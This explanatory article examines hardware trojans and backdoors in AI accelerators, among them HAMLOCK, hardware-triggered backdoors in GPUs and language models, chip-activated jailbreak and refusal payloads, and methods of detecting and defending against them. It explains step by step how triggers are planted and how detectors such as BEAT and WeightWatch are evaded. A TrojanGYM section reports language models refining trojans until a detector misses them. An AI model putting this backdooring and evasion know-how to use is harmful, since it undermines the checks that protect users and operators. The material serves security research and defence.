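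The second access need not be physical. Warnecke and colleagues mention a break-in, a routine inspection, remote access to the car, and infiltration of the company that deploys the model. Infiltrating the company could be the most efficient route, because one intruder might both copy the model and send the new weights to many cars in an update. An attacker with that much control could also put a backdoor directly into the model. That attack is simpler, but the trojan leaves the official model clean when the owner checks it.

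Different people can carry out the two parts of the attack, and neither needs to know the details of the other's work. This would suit a large organisation, which could put the trojan in every car of a certain type and later program only the few that belong to its targets. The other cars would continue to work normally. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires considerable resources, but think states and multinational corporations have them.

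The attacker may also have to reprogram the trojan if the model changes. Retraining changes the model's weights, and the trojan's replacements were calculated for the old ones. The researchers trained three networks further, for up to 20 passes through 4,400 images, and found that the backdoors still had a high success rate after these small updates. If the owner switches to a network with a different structure, the attacker has to obtain it, calculate another backdoor and program the trojan again.

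Some attacks avoid the second access because the attacker gives up some control over which images fail or what the wrong answer is. Examples are the design-software trojan by Ahmed and colleagues, the wiring attack by Heidary and Joardar, and the wrong keys of Xu and colleagues.

An attacker can keep that control without returning to the device if the customer hands over the model before the hardware is finished. In *HAMLOCK*, the manufacturer receives the network to build an accelerator for it. Amgain and colleagues similarly assume that one supplier prepares both the weights and the chip for a language model. This is realistic for custom devices, but a company that sells the same accelerator to thousands of customers will not usually see their models in advance.

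## What changes when the backdoor is divided between the model and the chip?

Warnecke and colleagues put their whole backdoor into the chip, which replaces clean weights with altered ones as it loads them. Most other backdoors are entirely in the model. Either way, a single component contains everything needed to turn a trigger into a wrong answer, so an inspector who examined that component closely enough could find the backdoor. Researchers from the universities of Tennessee and Florida first posted *HAMLOCK* in October 2025 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. It divides the backdoor between the model and the chip.

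The model recognises the trigger, and the chip changes the answer. Recognising a pattern in an image takes a lot of arithmetic, which the network already does but a hardware trojan would need extra circuitry to do. Changing the answer is easy for a circuit because it only has to raise one number. The attacker therefore edits a few weights so that one to three neurons produce unusually high outputs when the trigger is present. One small circuit monitors those neurons. When it detects the high outputs, a second circuit adds a large number to the score of the class the attacker wants.

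### The same image on a clean and an altered chip

In the traffic-sign example from the previous section, a third neuron reacted only to the trigger and fed equally into both scores. The attacker raised that neuron's weight in the right-of-way score from 1 to 2, so the network itself gave the wrong answer.

In a divided attack, both weights can stay at 1. The attacker instead builds a circuit that adds 20 to the right-of-way score whenever the third neuron's output is above 4.

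| Trigger | Chip | Third neuron | Stop score | Right-of-way score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | clean | 0 | 17 | 16 | stop |
| absent | altered | 0 | 17 | 16 | stop |
| present | clean | 8 | 25 | 24 | stop |
| present | altered | 8 | 25 | 44 | right of way |

On the clean chip, the third neuron reacts to the trigger but the answer stays the same.

Ordinary backdoor training doesn't produce a single neuron that reliably indicates the trigger. When HAMLOCK trained a network on poisoned images, each neuron's outputs for clean and triggered images overlapped, so a circuit would have had to monitor many neurons at once. HAMLOCK therefore set the weights directly.

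In the simplest version, the attacker picks a neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels directly, and sets all its weights to 0 except those for the pixels where the trigger will appear. Suppose the trigger covers three pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and their weights are 2, −1 and 3. The neuron's total is highest when the pixels are white, black and white, which gives 2 − 0 + 3 = 5. A grey patch of three 0.5s gives only 2. Adding a bias of −4.5 changes these totals to 0.5 and −2.5. Only the trigger, or something very like it, makes the total positive, so the circuit only has to check the sign bit.

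A defender might search the first layer for such a neuron, so the researchers also designed a version that uses three neurons in three randomly chosen layers. Deeper neurons don't receive the pixels directly and separate the two kinds of image less cleanly, so some clean images can push one of them over its threshold. The circuit acts only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds. If each neuron gave a false signal for one clean image in 20, independently of the others, all three would do so for one in 8,000.

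To limit side effects, the attacker uses about 100 clean images to pick neurons that the rest of the network barely depends on.

### How well the divided attack works

*HAMLOCK* tested both versions on MNIST digits, German traffic signs (GTSRB), and photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel square. Ranges in the table cover two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Wrong answers on a clean chip | One neuron, altered chip | Three neurons, altered chip | Largest loss of ordinary accuracy |
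|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB | 0.0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

The first three columns of percentages show how often a triggered image produced the attacker's chosen answer. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan levelled off at 83% because the altered network still had to produce the wrong answer by itself. In HAMLOCK, the chip overrides the network's output, so the attack works whenever the circuit detects the signal.

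Putting the last step in a circuit also allows more complicated triggers. The researchers tried a version with two patches, each signalled by its own neuron. Neither patch had any effect alone, but together they worked every time. The researchers also suggest requiring patches in a certain order, or adding a counter that keeps the trojan inactive until a car has driven a certain distance.

The attack requires a supplier with full access to both the model and the chip's design. In one scenario, the customer downloads a model that already contains the edits and hires a dishonest company to build an accelerator for it. In the other, the customer trains a clean model and the company edits it.

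The trojan must also be connected to the right neurons. This is simple on a chip built for one network, where each neuron's calculation has a fixed place. On a chip that runs many networks, only some of the arithmetic units would contain the trojan, and the supplier's software would have to assign the signalling neurons' calculations to those units. HAMLOCK covers custom chips for small devices, not GPUs or ordinary processors.

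### Why scanning the model finds no complete backdoor

A common way to look for a backdoor is to search for its effect. The scanner Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small pattern that makes a network assign many different images to the same class. If it tried the trigger on the edited model in the example, the model would still output "stop". No input can make the model turn the signal into a wrong answer, because the model file doesn't contain that step.

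Neural Cleanse missed HAMLOCK in every test, as did MNTD, which looks for statistical oddities in a network. But both also missed DFBA, an ordinary backdoor used for comparison, so these results are only weak evidence that dividing the attack makes it harder to detect.

Results from two other detectors are better evidence. IBD-PSC checks whether the network's answer for an image stays unusually stable when its parameters are scaled, and TED follows how the image's internal representation changes from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, IBD-PSC flagged all the images with DFBA's trigger and TED flagged 81.2%, while each also flagged about 8% of clean images. For one-neuron HAMLOCK, both did about as well as guessing: IBD-PSC flagged 4.6% of both triggered and clean images, and TED flagged 8.2% of triggered images and 5.9% of clean ones. Without the altered chip, the network processes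 a stop sign with the trigger normally and classifies it correctly.

For a similar reason, retraining didn't remove the backdoor. The one-neuron version kept its 100% success rate after several kinds of retraining and pruning, which removes neurons that seem unimportant. The three-neuron version still worked on at least 89.5% of triggered images. In one test, the defender had real triggered images with the correct labels. That didn't help, because retraining changes a network by correcting its mistakes, and the model was already classifying those images correctly.

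The edits to the model's weights would show up in a checksum, unlike a trojan hidden entirely in the chip. A customer who trained the model has the original weights, but may not be able to read the weights back from the finished device to compare them. Someone who downloaded the edited model has nothing to compare it with.

The customer can also test the finished device, where the wrong answers do appear, but would have to find a nine-pixel pattern without knowing what it looks like. The researchers tested the model with the trojan active using STRIP and BBCaL, two detectors that need only a system's inputs and outputs. Both mostly did about as well as guessing, but they also did badly against DFBA. A better detector might succeed, so this is weaker evidence than the results for the model alone.

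In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK researcher Swarup Bhunia says an effective defence would both check the manufactured silicon and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

### How much circuitry it takes

The researchers used commercial design software to estimate the trojan's overhead in accelerators for three networks. In each range, the lower figure is for the one-neuron version and the higher is for the three-neuron version.

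| Accelerator for | Normal area (μm²) | Added area | Normal power (mW) | Added power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05–0.06% | 51.6 | 0.02–0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08–0.10% | 0.7 | 1.14–3.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | less than 0.01% | 186.7 | up to 0.01% |

The trojan is the same size in all three accelerators, at 71 or 100 square micrometres. The percentages vary because the accelerators differ in size and power use. The VGG-16 accelerator reuses a few arithmetic units many times, which makes it very small and low-power, so the same trojan is a larger share of it. The overhead of "as low as 0.01%" in the paper's abstract is the best case.

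These are estimates for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process. The researchers did not manufacture a chip or run physical trojan tests, which they considered impractical on such a small circuit. Their design reads 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas many small accelerators use 8-bit integers. An integer version could presumably check the highest bits instead, but rounding might make the signal less distinct.

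### Models that misbehave on an unaltered chip

An attacker can also make a model fail on particular GPUs that nobody has tampered with, because different chips add numbers in different orders and rounding makes the order matter. With 16-bit numbers, a chip that adds 0.003 to 8 gets 8 after rounding, and adding another 0.003 still gives 8. A chip that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.006, and adding that to 8 gives 8.0078, the next number the format can hold. This difference can change the model's answer if two classes have almost the same score.

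Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, created such near-ties on purpose. They picked an image, adjusted the model until its top two classes scored almost equally, and then made small changes until two GPUs gave different answers. They tested three image networks on five configurations of Nvidia GPUs. The attack worked more than 90% of the time for almost every pair of configurations, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. It failed for one network on a pair that computed identical results.

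This attack is much narrower than HAMLOCK. It affects only images chosen in advance, not every image with a certain patch, and it became ineffective with more than four target images in one model. It is also easier to remove: after a single step of retraining on clean data, the backdoor survived in 6% of cases for one network and in less than 1% for the other two. Still, the attacker doesn't need access to the chip's design or manufacture, and a company that tests its model on one type of GPU and runs it on another could miss the backdoor.

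*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) applied the idea to a language model, Qwen3-4B. The platform alone triggers the backdoor, whatever the user types. One small set of added weights amplifies the numerical differences between platforms, and a second set links the target platform's differences to malicious behaviour. The attack worked on hardware including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. In one case, the model wrote code with exploitable security flaws only when it ran on the target platform.

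### Why a language model needs a different payload

HAMLOCK's payload suits a classifier, which gives one answer from a fixed list. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

If a trojan added a large number to the score of "No" once, the model would write "No" and then continue without further interference. If the trojan did so at every step, the output would be "No No No No". The trojan could store a whole sentence, but it would produce the same one for every prompt. That wouldn't work for an attacker who wants the model to speak badly of whatever the user asks about, which requires "I don't like Paris" in one conversation and "I don't like chess" in another.

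Amgain and colleagues, most of whom also worked on HAMLOCK, therefore leave the wording to the model. They first considered activation steering, an existing technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal values. For Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers. When the researchers kept 2,048 of them, the model refused 53% to 82% of triggered requests, depending on which numbers they kept. With 100, it refused only 13% to 27%, so a chip would have to store and add many numbers.

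In their solution, the attacker edits the model so that a rare combination of internal values leads to the malicious response. Ordinary text is very unlikely to produce this combination, but the altered chip writes it into the model's calculation when it detects the trigger. In the same test, overwriting ten values at each of two layers made the model refuse every triggered request. The chip leaves the other internal values unchanged, so the model still has the information from the prompt and can fit its response to it.

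The attacker also trains the model with decoys, which are random numbers in the same places paired with the model's normal response, so it learns to react only to the right combination and not to any disturbance. The weights then contain the malicious behaviour, but a user's text cannot trigger it. Triggering it requires the key in the chip, which contains none of the malicious wording.

### Comparing activations

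Detecting the trigger is also harder in a language model, because a trigger word can appear anywhere in a prompt and the internal values it produces depend on the words before it. Amgain and colleagues first tried HAMLOCK's method, in which the circuit checks whether one neuron's output exceeds a threshold. Greater separation between clean and triggered outputs made the circuit more reliable but also made the backdoor easier for a defender to notice. With little separation, the circuit detected 78.88% of triggered prompts, and WeightWatch, a scanner that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in the weights, flagged only 4.5% of them. With the widest separation they tried, the circuit detected 98.26%, but WeightWatch flagged 87.5%.

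The new detector instead checks which neuron has the higher output in each of up to eight pairs. Here is an example with two pairs.

| Word | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | A above B? | C above D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary word 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | no | yes |
| ordinary word 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| trigger word | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |

None of the trigger word's values is unusually large. Only the combination of the two comparisons gives it away.

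The attacker looks for pairs whose comparisons rule out different ordinary words, then edits the weights slightly to widen the gaps. Pairs picked at random would set off the trojan by accident too often. If each of eight comparisons held for half of all ordinary words, and they were independent, all eight would hold for one word in 256, and a 100-word prompt would set off the trojan about a third of the time. In tests on three language models, the finished detector responded to 98% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and to 0.7% to 1.7% of those without it.

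WeightWatch then did no better than guessing. By contrast, it flagged every triggered prompt for BadEdit, a backdoor contained entirely in the model.

### Triggers that the model writes itself

A language model processes its own output as it generates a response, so the trigger doesn't have to come from the user. Suppose the trigger is "OpenAI" and someone asks the model to recommend an AI assistant. If the model mentions OpenAI in its answer, the trojan detects the word and changes the rest of the response. Amgain and colleagues call this a self-generated trigger. A filter that checks only users' prompts can't catch one.

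This is possible because the accelerator processes the prompt in one phase and generates the answer in another. The trojan can ignore the first phase, so the same word in a user's prompt has no effect. A model-only backdoor doesn't have direct access to which phase is running.

The researchers tested whether triggers in prompts could make the model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones (a jailbreak), or make negative remarks about the user's topic. They tested self-generated triggers only for refusals.

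| Goal and type of trigger | Qwen2.5-3B, clean chip | Qwen2.5-3B, altered chip | Llama-2-7B, clean chip | Llama-2-7B, altered chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, in the prompt | 3.3% | 99.9% | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Jailbreak, in the prompt | 3.1% | 82.4% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| Negative remarks, in the prompt | 0.5% | 96.7% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Refusal, self-generated | 6.4% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different success rates of up to 99.5% for triggers in prompts and 99.9% for self-generated ones. On two larger models, with 16 billion and 70 billion parameters, the success rate for triggers in prompts ranged from 69.2% to 96.0%.

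The attack is sometimes less reliable or easier to detect. In a harder test of the OpenAI trigger, with prompts involving closely related names, the self-generated version caused refusals in 76% of cases, compared with 15% without the trojan. The related names never triggered it. In the main test, the trojan raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusals of ordinary prompts from 10.4% to 17.4%, which users might notice.

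Scanners that examined only the edited model missed the attack, for much the same reason as with HAMLOCK. But BEAT, a detector for jailbreak backdoors, could catch it when testing the model and chip together. BEAT adds a harmful request to a prompt and checks whether the reply departs from the usual refusal. When the malicious response began with the first token, BEAT detected 93% of triggered prompts on Llama-2-7B and 97% on Qwen2.5-3B, with false alarms on 5% of clean prompts.

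The researchers then delayed the response by 32 tokens because BEAT relies on the first few tokens, and BEAT's detection rate fell to between 5% and 12%. They nevertheless say their attack evades defences without being tailored to any of them.

### What the hardware test covers

Amgain and colleagues added their trojan to an open-source FPGA design that runs a language model with 260,000 parameters. The smallest model in their attack tests, GPT-2-XL, has 1.5 billion, nearly 6,000 times as many. The trojan raised the estimated power use from 10.294 to 10.301 watts, or 0.07%. The FPGA draws most of that power regardless of activity. The increase is 0.9% relative to the power used for computing.

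The figures for circuit size are less convincing. The researchers report that the trojan added only four look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of an FPGA, to about 233,000. But comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 bits, and each block takes at most six bits as input, so even one comparison should need more than four blocks. The reported share of blocks in use rose from 25.78% to 25.82%, which would mean about 360 more blocks. The researchers note that the design software gives slightly different results each time, so it may have used fewer blocks elsewhere in the circuit. Even 360 more blocks would increase the circuit's size by less than 0.2%.

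They also simulated the circuit and confirmed that it overwrites the right values at the right moment, but the simulation did not test whether the tiny model then gave a malicious answer. The high success rates come from much larger models that don't run on this design, so the circuit and the attack have only been tested separately.

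## Can a trojan in an accelerator be found or made harmless?

How hard it is to find a trojan depends mainly on whether the defender has a golden reference, which is a chip or design known to be unaltered. A defender who has one only needs to look for differences. Without one, they must work out what an unfamiliar circuit does and whether any of it is malicious.

| What the defender has | Main method | What it can miss |
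|---|---|---|
| Trusted layout | compare it with images of the chip | trojans already in the layout, subtle changes to transistors |
| Trusted chip | compare power use or emissions | trojans with less effect than the normal variation between chips |
| Source code of the IP core | formal verification | changes made later in the supply chain |
| Only the finished device | test it or reverse engineer it | rare triggers, circuits whose purpose is unclear |

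### Testing for a rare trigger

Logic testing feeds inputs to a chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. It requires no access to the chip's internals, and manufacturers already use it to find defects. Trojans are harder to find this way because their designers pick triggers that tests are unlikely to include, whereas most defects cause frequent errors.

If each random test has a probability p of activating the trojan, the probability that n independent tests activate it at least once is:

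1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a trigger that occurs in one input in a billion, 100,000 tests have only a 0.01% chance of success.

| Random tests | Chance of activating the trojan |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1% |
| 693 million | 50% |
| 3 billion | 95% |

At 1,000 tests a second, three billion tests would take about 35 days. A tester could manage that, but the attacker can easily make the trigger rarer. If the trigger is a single 64-bit value, finding it at the same rate would take almost 600 million years on average.

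The formula doesn't cover trojans triggered by something other than an input, such as a counter or, in Warnecke and colleagues' attack, later programming by the attacker.

### Comparing the chip with a trusted layout

If a foundry adds a trojan, the chip will differ from the layout the foundry received. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliably inspectors can find such differences in four chips, one each from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer circuitry.

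Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team secretly made ten changes to each layout instead. In four places, the altered layout showed filler, which performs no function, where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, it showed a different logic cell from the one on the chip.

A second team had to find the changes. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and aligned the pictures with the layout. Software then compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the layout.

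| Chip | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software needed another two to five hours per chip. There were 517 false alarms across the four chips, 360 of them on the newest. Those 360 are 0.025% of that chip's cells, few enough for a person to check. The university's announcement gives 500 false alarms for the three older chips, but the researchers' own results show 157.

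Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to test whether poor image quality or similar-looking cells had caused the three misses. Their method compares the positions of vias, the vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type into one clean pattern. A cell is suspicious if its dots fit another type's pattern better than the pattern of the type named in the layout.

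This method found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers suggest combining the two methods because they fail for different reasons.

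Better pictures won't distinguish every type of cell, because some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias. Dorschel and colleagues score the similarity of two cells by the share of their vias that match, so a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. Five pairs of cell types on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. Most of these pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a bit on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

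An attacker could exploit these pairs. The researchers designed a small processor in which swapping two cells made a security check approve every request. They didn't manufacture the processor. The sabotage also had no trigger, so it would show up as soon as a program tried to use a privilege it should not have. A trojan that waits for a trigger would require many more swaps.

Designers can prevent such swaps by not using the cells in the identical pairs. For the 28 nm processor, this meant excluding nine cell types, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belongs in the design.

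Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. The sample is informative because a foundry normally makes all the chips in a batch from the same masks. But if an attacker altered only 1% of the chips, an inspector who examined ten would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of picking an altered one.

The team photographed less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about five months for a chip of 100 square millimetres, and datacentre chips can be several times larger, with finer circuitry. The method also misses changes to a transistor's electrical properties that leave its shape unchanged. Special imaging can reveal some of these, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be extremely costly for a whole chip.

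### Comparing the chip with a trusted chip

A defender with a trusted chip can look for a trojan by comparing that chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions with those of a suspect chip running the same inputs. This can reveal a trojan that hasn't activated, because the circuit that checks for the trigger uses power all the time.

A defender can obtain a reference by measuring several chips, then destroying some of them to compare their circuits with a trusted layout. If the circuits match, the defender can check the remaining chips against the traces recorded from the destroyed ones. This doesn't work if the trojan was in the design from the start, because every chip then contains it.

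Trojans are hard to detect from power use mainly because trojan-free chips of the same design also differ slightly. Suppose chips vary by 2% and a trojan adds 0.05%. Measuring total power won't reveal the trojan, and recording more traces won't help, since averaging removes measurement noise but not real differences between chips. Measuring a small area may work better. If the area around the trojan normally uses 1% of the chip's power, the trojan raises that area's power use by 5%, which is more than the normal variation. But the defender must measure the right area, and *HAMLOCK* points out that this often requires special on-chip sensors, which are hard to design.

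### Checking the source code of an IP core

A customer who has an IP core's source code can use formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a circuit has a certain property for every possible input. For the part of an accelerator that loads weights, the property might be:

weight entering the multiplier = weight read from memory, for every address

A trojan that replaces weights at a few addresses violates this property. The tester doesn't have to guess those addresses, because the software looks for any case in which the property fails. If the trojan's memory is still empty, the software must also check every value an attacker could later store there.

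Formal verification requires someone to choose the right property and have the code, but many vendors encrypt their cores. Warnecke and colleagues consider it ineffective in their scenario because the designer or supplier who would perform it is the attacker. They raise a similar objection to proof-carrying hardware, in which the vendor supplies a proof along with the core, and add that this approach scales poorly to large circuits.

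Other detectors learn from examples to recognise suspicious code. One of them, GNN4TJ, converts the code into a graph of how data flow through the circuit, then uses a neural network to classify the graph as clean or altered. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against trojans written by language models.

The original detector had learned from only 23 designs and found none of 14 such trojans, partly because it ran out of time on larger circuits. After the researchers rebuilt it and trained it on 884 clean and 3,536 altered designs, it found seven. Most accelerator trojans subtly change a circuit's results under certain conditions, and the rebuilt detector found only one of the four trojans of this kind.

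The researchers then let four language models see the detector's verdicts and revise their trojans up to three times. Each model had to add four kinds of trojan to four circuits, for a total of 64 cases. On the first attempt, 12.5% evaded the detector. By the fourth, 36% did, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 11 of its 16 cases.

Sreekumar and colleagues count the other 64% of cases as detections, but this overstates the detector's success, because in about 40% of all cases the model's final code was invalid or failed a functional test. Of the cases that ended with a working trojan, about 60% evaded the detector. None of the circuits was a neural network accelerator, but the results show that a detector's score on familiar examples is a poor guide to how well it will do against an attacker who can test trojans against it.

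### When the defender has only the finished device

A customer who buys a closed accelerator has no trusted layout, trusted chip or source code. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the only viable way to find a trojan is then to reverse engineer the circuit and look for malicious functions, which they call "out of reach in practice". Even after recovering an ASIC's netlist or decoding an FPGA's bitstream, an inspector would have no description of what the circuit should do. States have the resources for this, but Warnecke and colleagues note that the effort doesn't scale to large numbers of samples.

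This doesn't contradict the results of Puschner and colleagues, whose inspectors had a golden reference. Their software only had to check whether each cell matched the type named in the layout, without determining what any of the 1.5 million cells on the newest chip was for. Warnecke and colleagues consider a trojan that a designer or supplier put into the design itself. The layout would then contain the trojan too, so even a perfect comparison with the chip would find no difference.

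A customer's chances of finding a trojan depend on who inserted it. If the foundry did, the chip's designer can look for it by comparing images of the chip with its own layout. If the IP vendor did, that comparison won't reveal it, because the layout already contains the trojan, and someone has to examine the vendor's code or the recovered netlist. Even then, a suspicious circuit may turn out to be a harmless test feature or an honest mistake.

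### How strong are claims that a trojan is undetectable?

*HAMLOCK* calls its trojan undetectable because it adds as little as 0.01% to a chip's area and power use, less than the normal variation between chips. The researchers considered logic testing and side-channel analysis but ran neither. Their argument about logic testing is convincing, because random inputs are very unlikely to contain the patch of pixels that triggers the trojan. The argument about power is weaker, because the increase reached 3.39% in one of their three accelerators.

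Imaging can also reveal a trojan that changes only a small percentage of a chip. Puschner and colleagues made ten changes to the 28 nm chip, affecting 0.0007% of its cells, and the inspectors found seven of the changes, including all four added cells. Someone with a trusted layout could probably find HAMLOCK's trojan in the same way. It is hard to find mainly because the dishonest supplier designs the chip, so the customer has no such layout.

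Amgain and colleagues say that their trojan for language models evades inspection of the hardware's source code, but they don't give detection rates. They argue that the detector GNN4TJ would miss it because the trojan adds very little logic and contains none of the structures that GNN4TJ learned to recognise. Other detectors look for wires that rarely change and then search for inputs that make them change. Amgain and colleagues expect these to miss the trojan too, because each of its comparisons holds for about half of all inputs, so it has no such wires.

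The paper's own simulation casts doubt on the second argument. Across 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, the wire that activates the payload never switched on, although the wires for the individual comparisons often did. A tool that looks for rarely active wires might well flag the payload wire.

The random inputs are also weak evidence of how often ordinary prompts would activate the trojan. In the tests on full language models, the trojan's detector responded to at least 0.7% of prompts without the trigger. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary prompts would set it off about seven times, with only a 0.1% chance that none did. The owner would still have to recognise the resulting answers as wrong. The researchers left out physical tests such as side-channel analysis, so it is unknown whether they would find the trojan on a real chip.

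### Comparing answers with trusted software

An owner who can't find a trojan can still look for its effects by running the same model in trusted software on an ordinary processor and comparing the answers with the accelerator's. This works against trojans that replace weights and backdoors divided between the model and the chip, because both produce the wrong answer only on the altered chip. It doesn't reveal an ordinary backdoor in the model, which gives the same wrong answer on both chips.

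The software must run the quantized version of the model, because quantization alone changes some answers. A chip that uses only integers can match the software exactly, because the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum. With floating-point numbers, the owner has to allow for small rounding differences.

Comparing the scores for every class with their correct values, rather than checking only the final answer, may expose a trojan without the trigger. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker doubled the third neuron's weight in the right-of-way score. Suppose that neuron outputs 0.5 for a normal stop sign instead of 0. The right-of-way score should then be 16.5 but comes out as 17. The stop score is 17.5, so the answer is still correct, but the comparison shows the error. Real networks probably have many such small outputs. This wouldn't work against HAMLOCK, which changes no scores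 until its trigger appears.

The amount of extra computing depends on how many answers the owner checks. If the accelerator is 20 times as fast as the processor, as Google's first TPU roughly was, one processor can check at most 5% of the inputs. If it picks them at random, it has a 5% chance of catching any one wrong answer. The owner would have an even chance of catching at least one only after the attacker had used the trigger 14 times. The check may also come too late, for example after a car has driven past a stop sign.

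Checking before deployment isn't enough, because the attacker may program the trojan later. Warnecke and colleagues add that a mismatch doesn't reveal the trigger, and that suitable methods for combining hardware and software testing in this way don't exist yet. Monitoring the network's internal values while it runs might help, but they expect the overhead to cancel much of the accelerator's advantage.

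### Reordering the weights

Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which weights enter the chip, so that their trojan can't find its targets. The order of the products in a sum doesn't matter, as long as each weight still meets the right input. The neuron from the earlier examples has weights 2, −1 and 3 and inputs 4, 5 and 1. If the owner moves the last weight and input to the front, the total is still 6:

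3 × 1 + 2 × 4 + (−1) × 5 = 6

Suppose a trojan is set to write −3 over the third weight, which used to be 3. After the weights are reordered, it replaces −1 instead, and the total becomes 3 + 8 − 15 = −4. The attacker's backdoor no longer works, but the neuron still gives a wrong result. Reordering therefore turns targeted sabotage into a more or less random error, which an accuracy test or a comparison with software may reveal if it is large enough.

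Software can reorder the neurons of a whole layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, before loading the model, so this should add little overhead while the network runs. The attacker can recalculate the targets unless the owner keeps the new order secret and changes it from time to time.

Reordering doesn't help if the dishonest supplier also provides the software that places the model on the chip, as can happen with HAMLOCK. It also doesn't stop a trojan that changes the final scores directly, because swapping the positions of two classes would only change which wrong answer the trojan produces. Warnecke and colleagues did not test the defence, and it would leave the trojan in place.

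### Using chips from several suppliers

An owner can also run the same model on chips from different suppliers and compare the results. If two chips disagree, something is wrong, and adding a third lets the system go with the majority and keep working. This takes two or three times as much hardware and energy, and the model has to be adapted to each chip.

If each chip in a three-chip system independently had a 1% chance of containing a trojan, about 0.03% of systems would have trojans in at least two chips. The majority vote would be wrong only if those trojans also reacted to the same trigger and gave the same wrong answer.

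The chips may not be independent, though. Rival products can contain the same licensed core or come from the same foundry, and a single trojan could then affect all three. Two chip suppliers might also cooperate, as a chip supplier and a dishonest model provider do in the scenario Amgain and colleagues consider.

A disagreement isn't proof of a trojan either. Models can give different answers on unaltered chips because of rounding, and an attacker can deliberately make a model do this. With language models, a tiny difference in one score can change a word and then everything after it, so a simple majority vote on the text won't work.

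### Open designs and trusted foundries

Warnecke and colleagues describe two opposite ways to protect a design. A company can restrict access to it, vet every employee involved, and verify all design tools and licensed cores, or it can publish the design so that outsiders can check it. Warnecke and colleagues do not give the cost of either approach.

Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it carefully. The missing privilege check that Hasan and colleagues found was in an open-source NVIDIA design. But an open design can provide the reference that buyers of closed chips lack. If outsiders have checked the design and can reproduce the layout from it, they can compare that layout with images of the finished chip. On an FPGA, the owner can build a bitstream from the checked design and load it to replace an accelerator that may contain a trojan.

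An open design can't prevent a foundry from manufacturing a different chip. Warnecke and colleagues therefore conclude that security-critical accelerators require a trusted production facility. An advanced factory costs billions of dollars, and few companies can build one. The European Union and the United States subsidise domestic chip production, partly to gain more control over the supply chain. A domestic factory is easier to supervise, but its employees could still alter a layout.

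Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with cheaper measures: strict access controls, a record of every change, and cryptographic protection of the layout on its way to the foundry. They then recommend avoiding cells that look alike and testing every chip's functions and power use. For chips that need stronger assurance, they would add microscope inspection, which costs far more than the other checks but can find replaced cells no matter how rare the trojan's trigger is.

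## Do the practical obstacles make these attacks unlikely?

Real attacks on accelerators may be rare even if every published result is correct. The experiments depended on conditions that the researchers arranged, such as physical access to the device or a copy of the model, and real attackers often have easier options.

### The sceptical case

The first obstacle is access. An attacker usually needs physical access to a chip to measure it or freeze its memory, and outsiders can't enter a well-guarded datacentre. Planting a trojan requires a position in the supply chain, and Warnecke and colleagues' trojan also requires access to the device after deployment.

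The attacker also usually needs the network's weights to force a chosen wrong answer, and someone who has stolen those already has the most valuable part of the model. A foundry or IP vendor rarely has the weights, because the model may not exist when the chip is designed or made.

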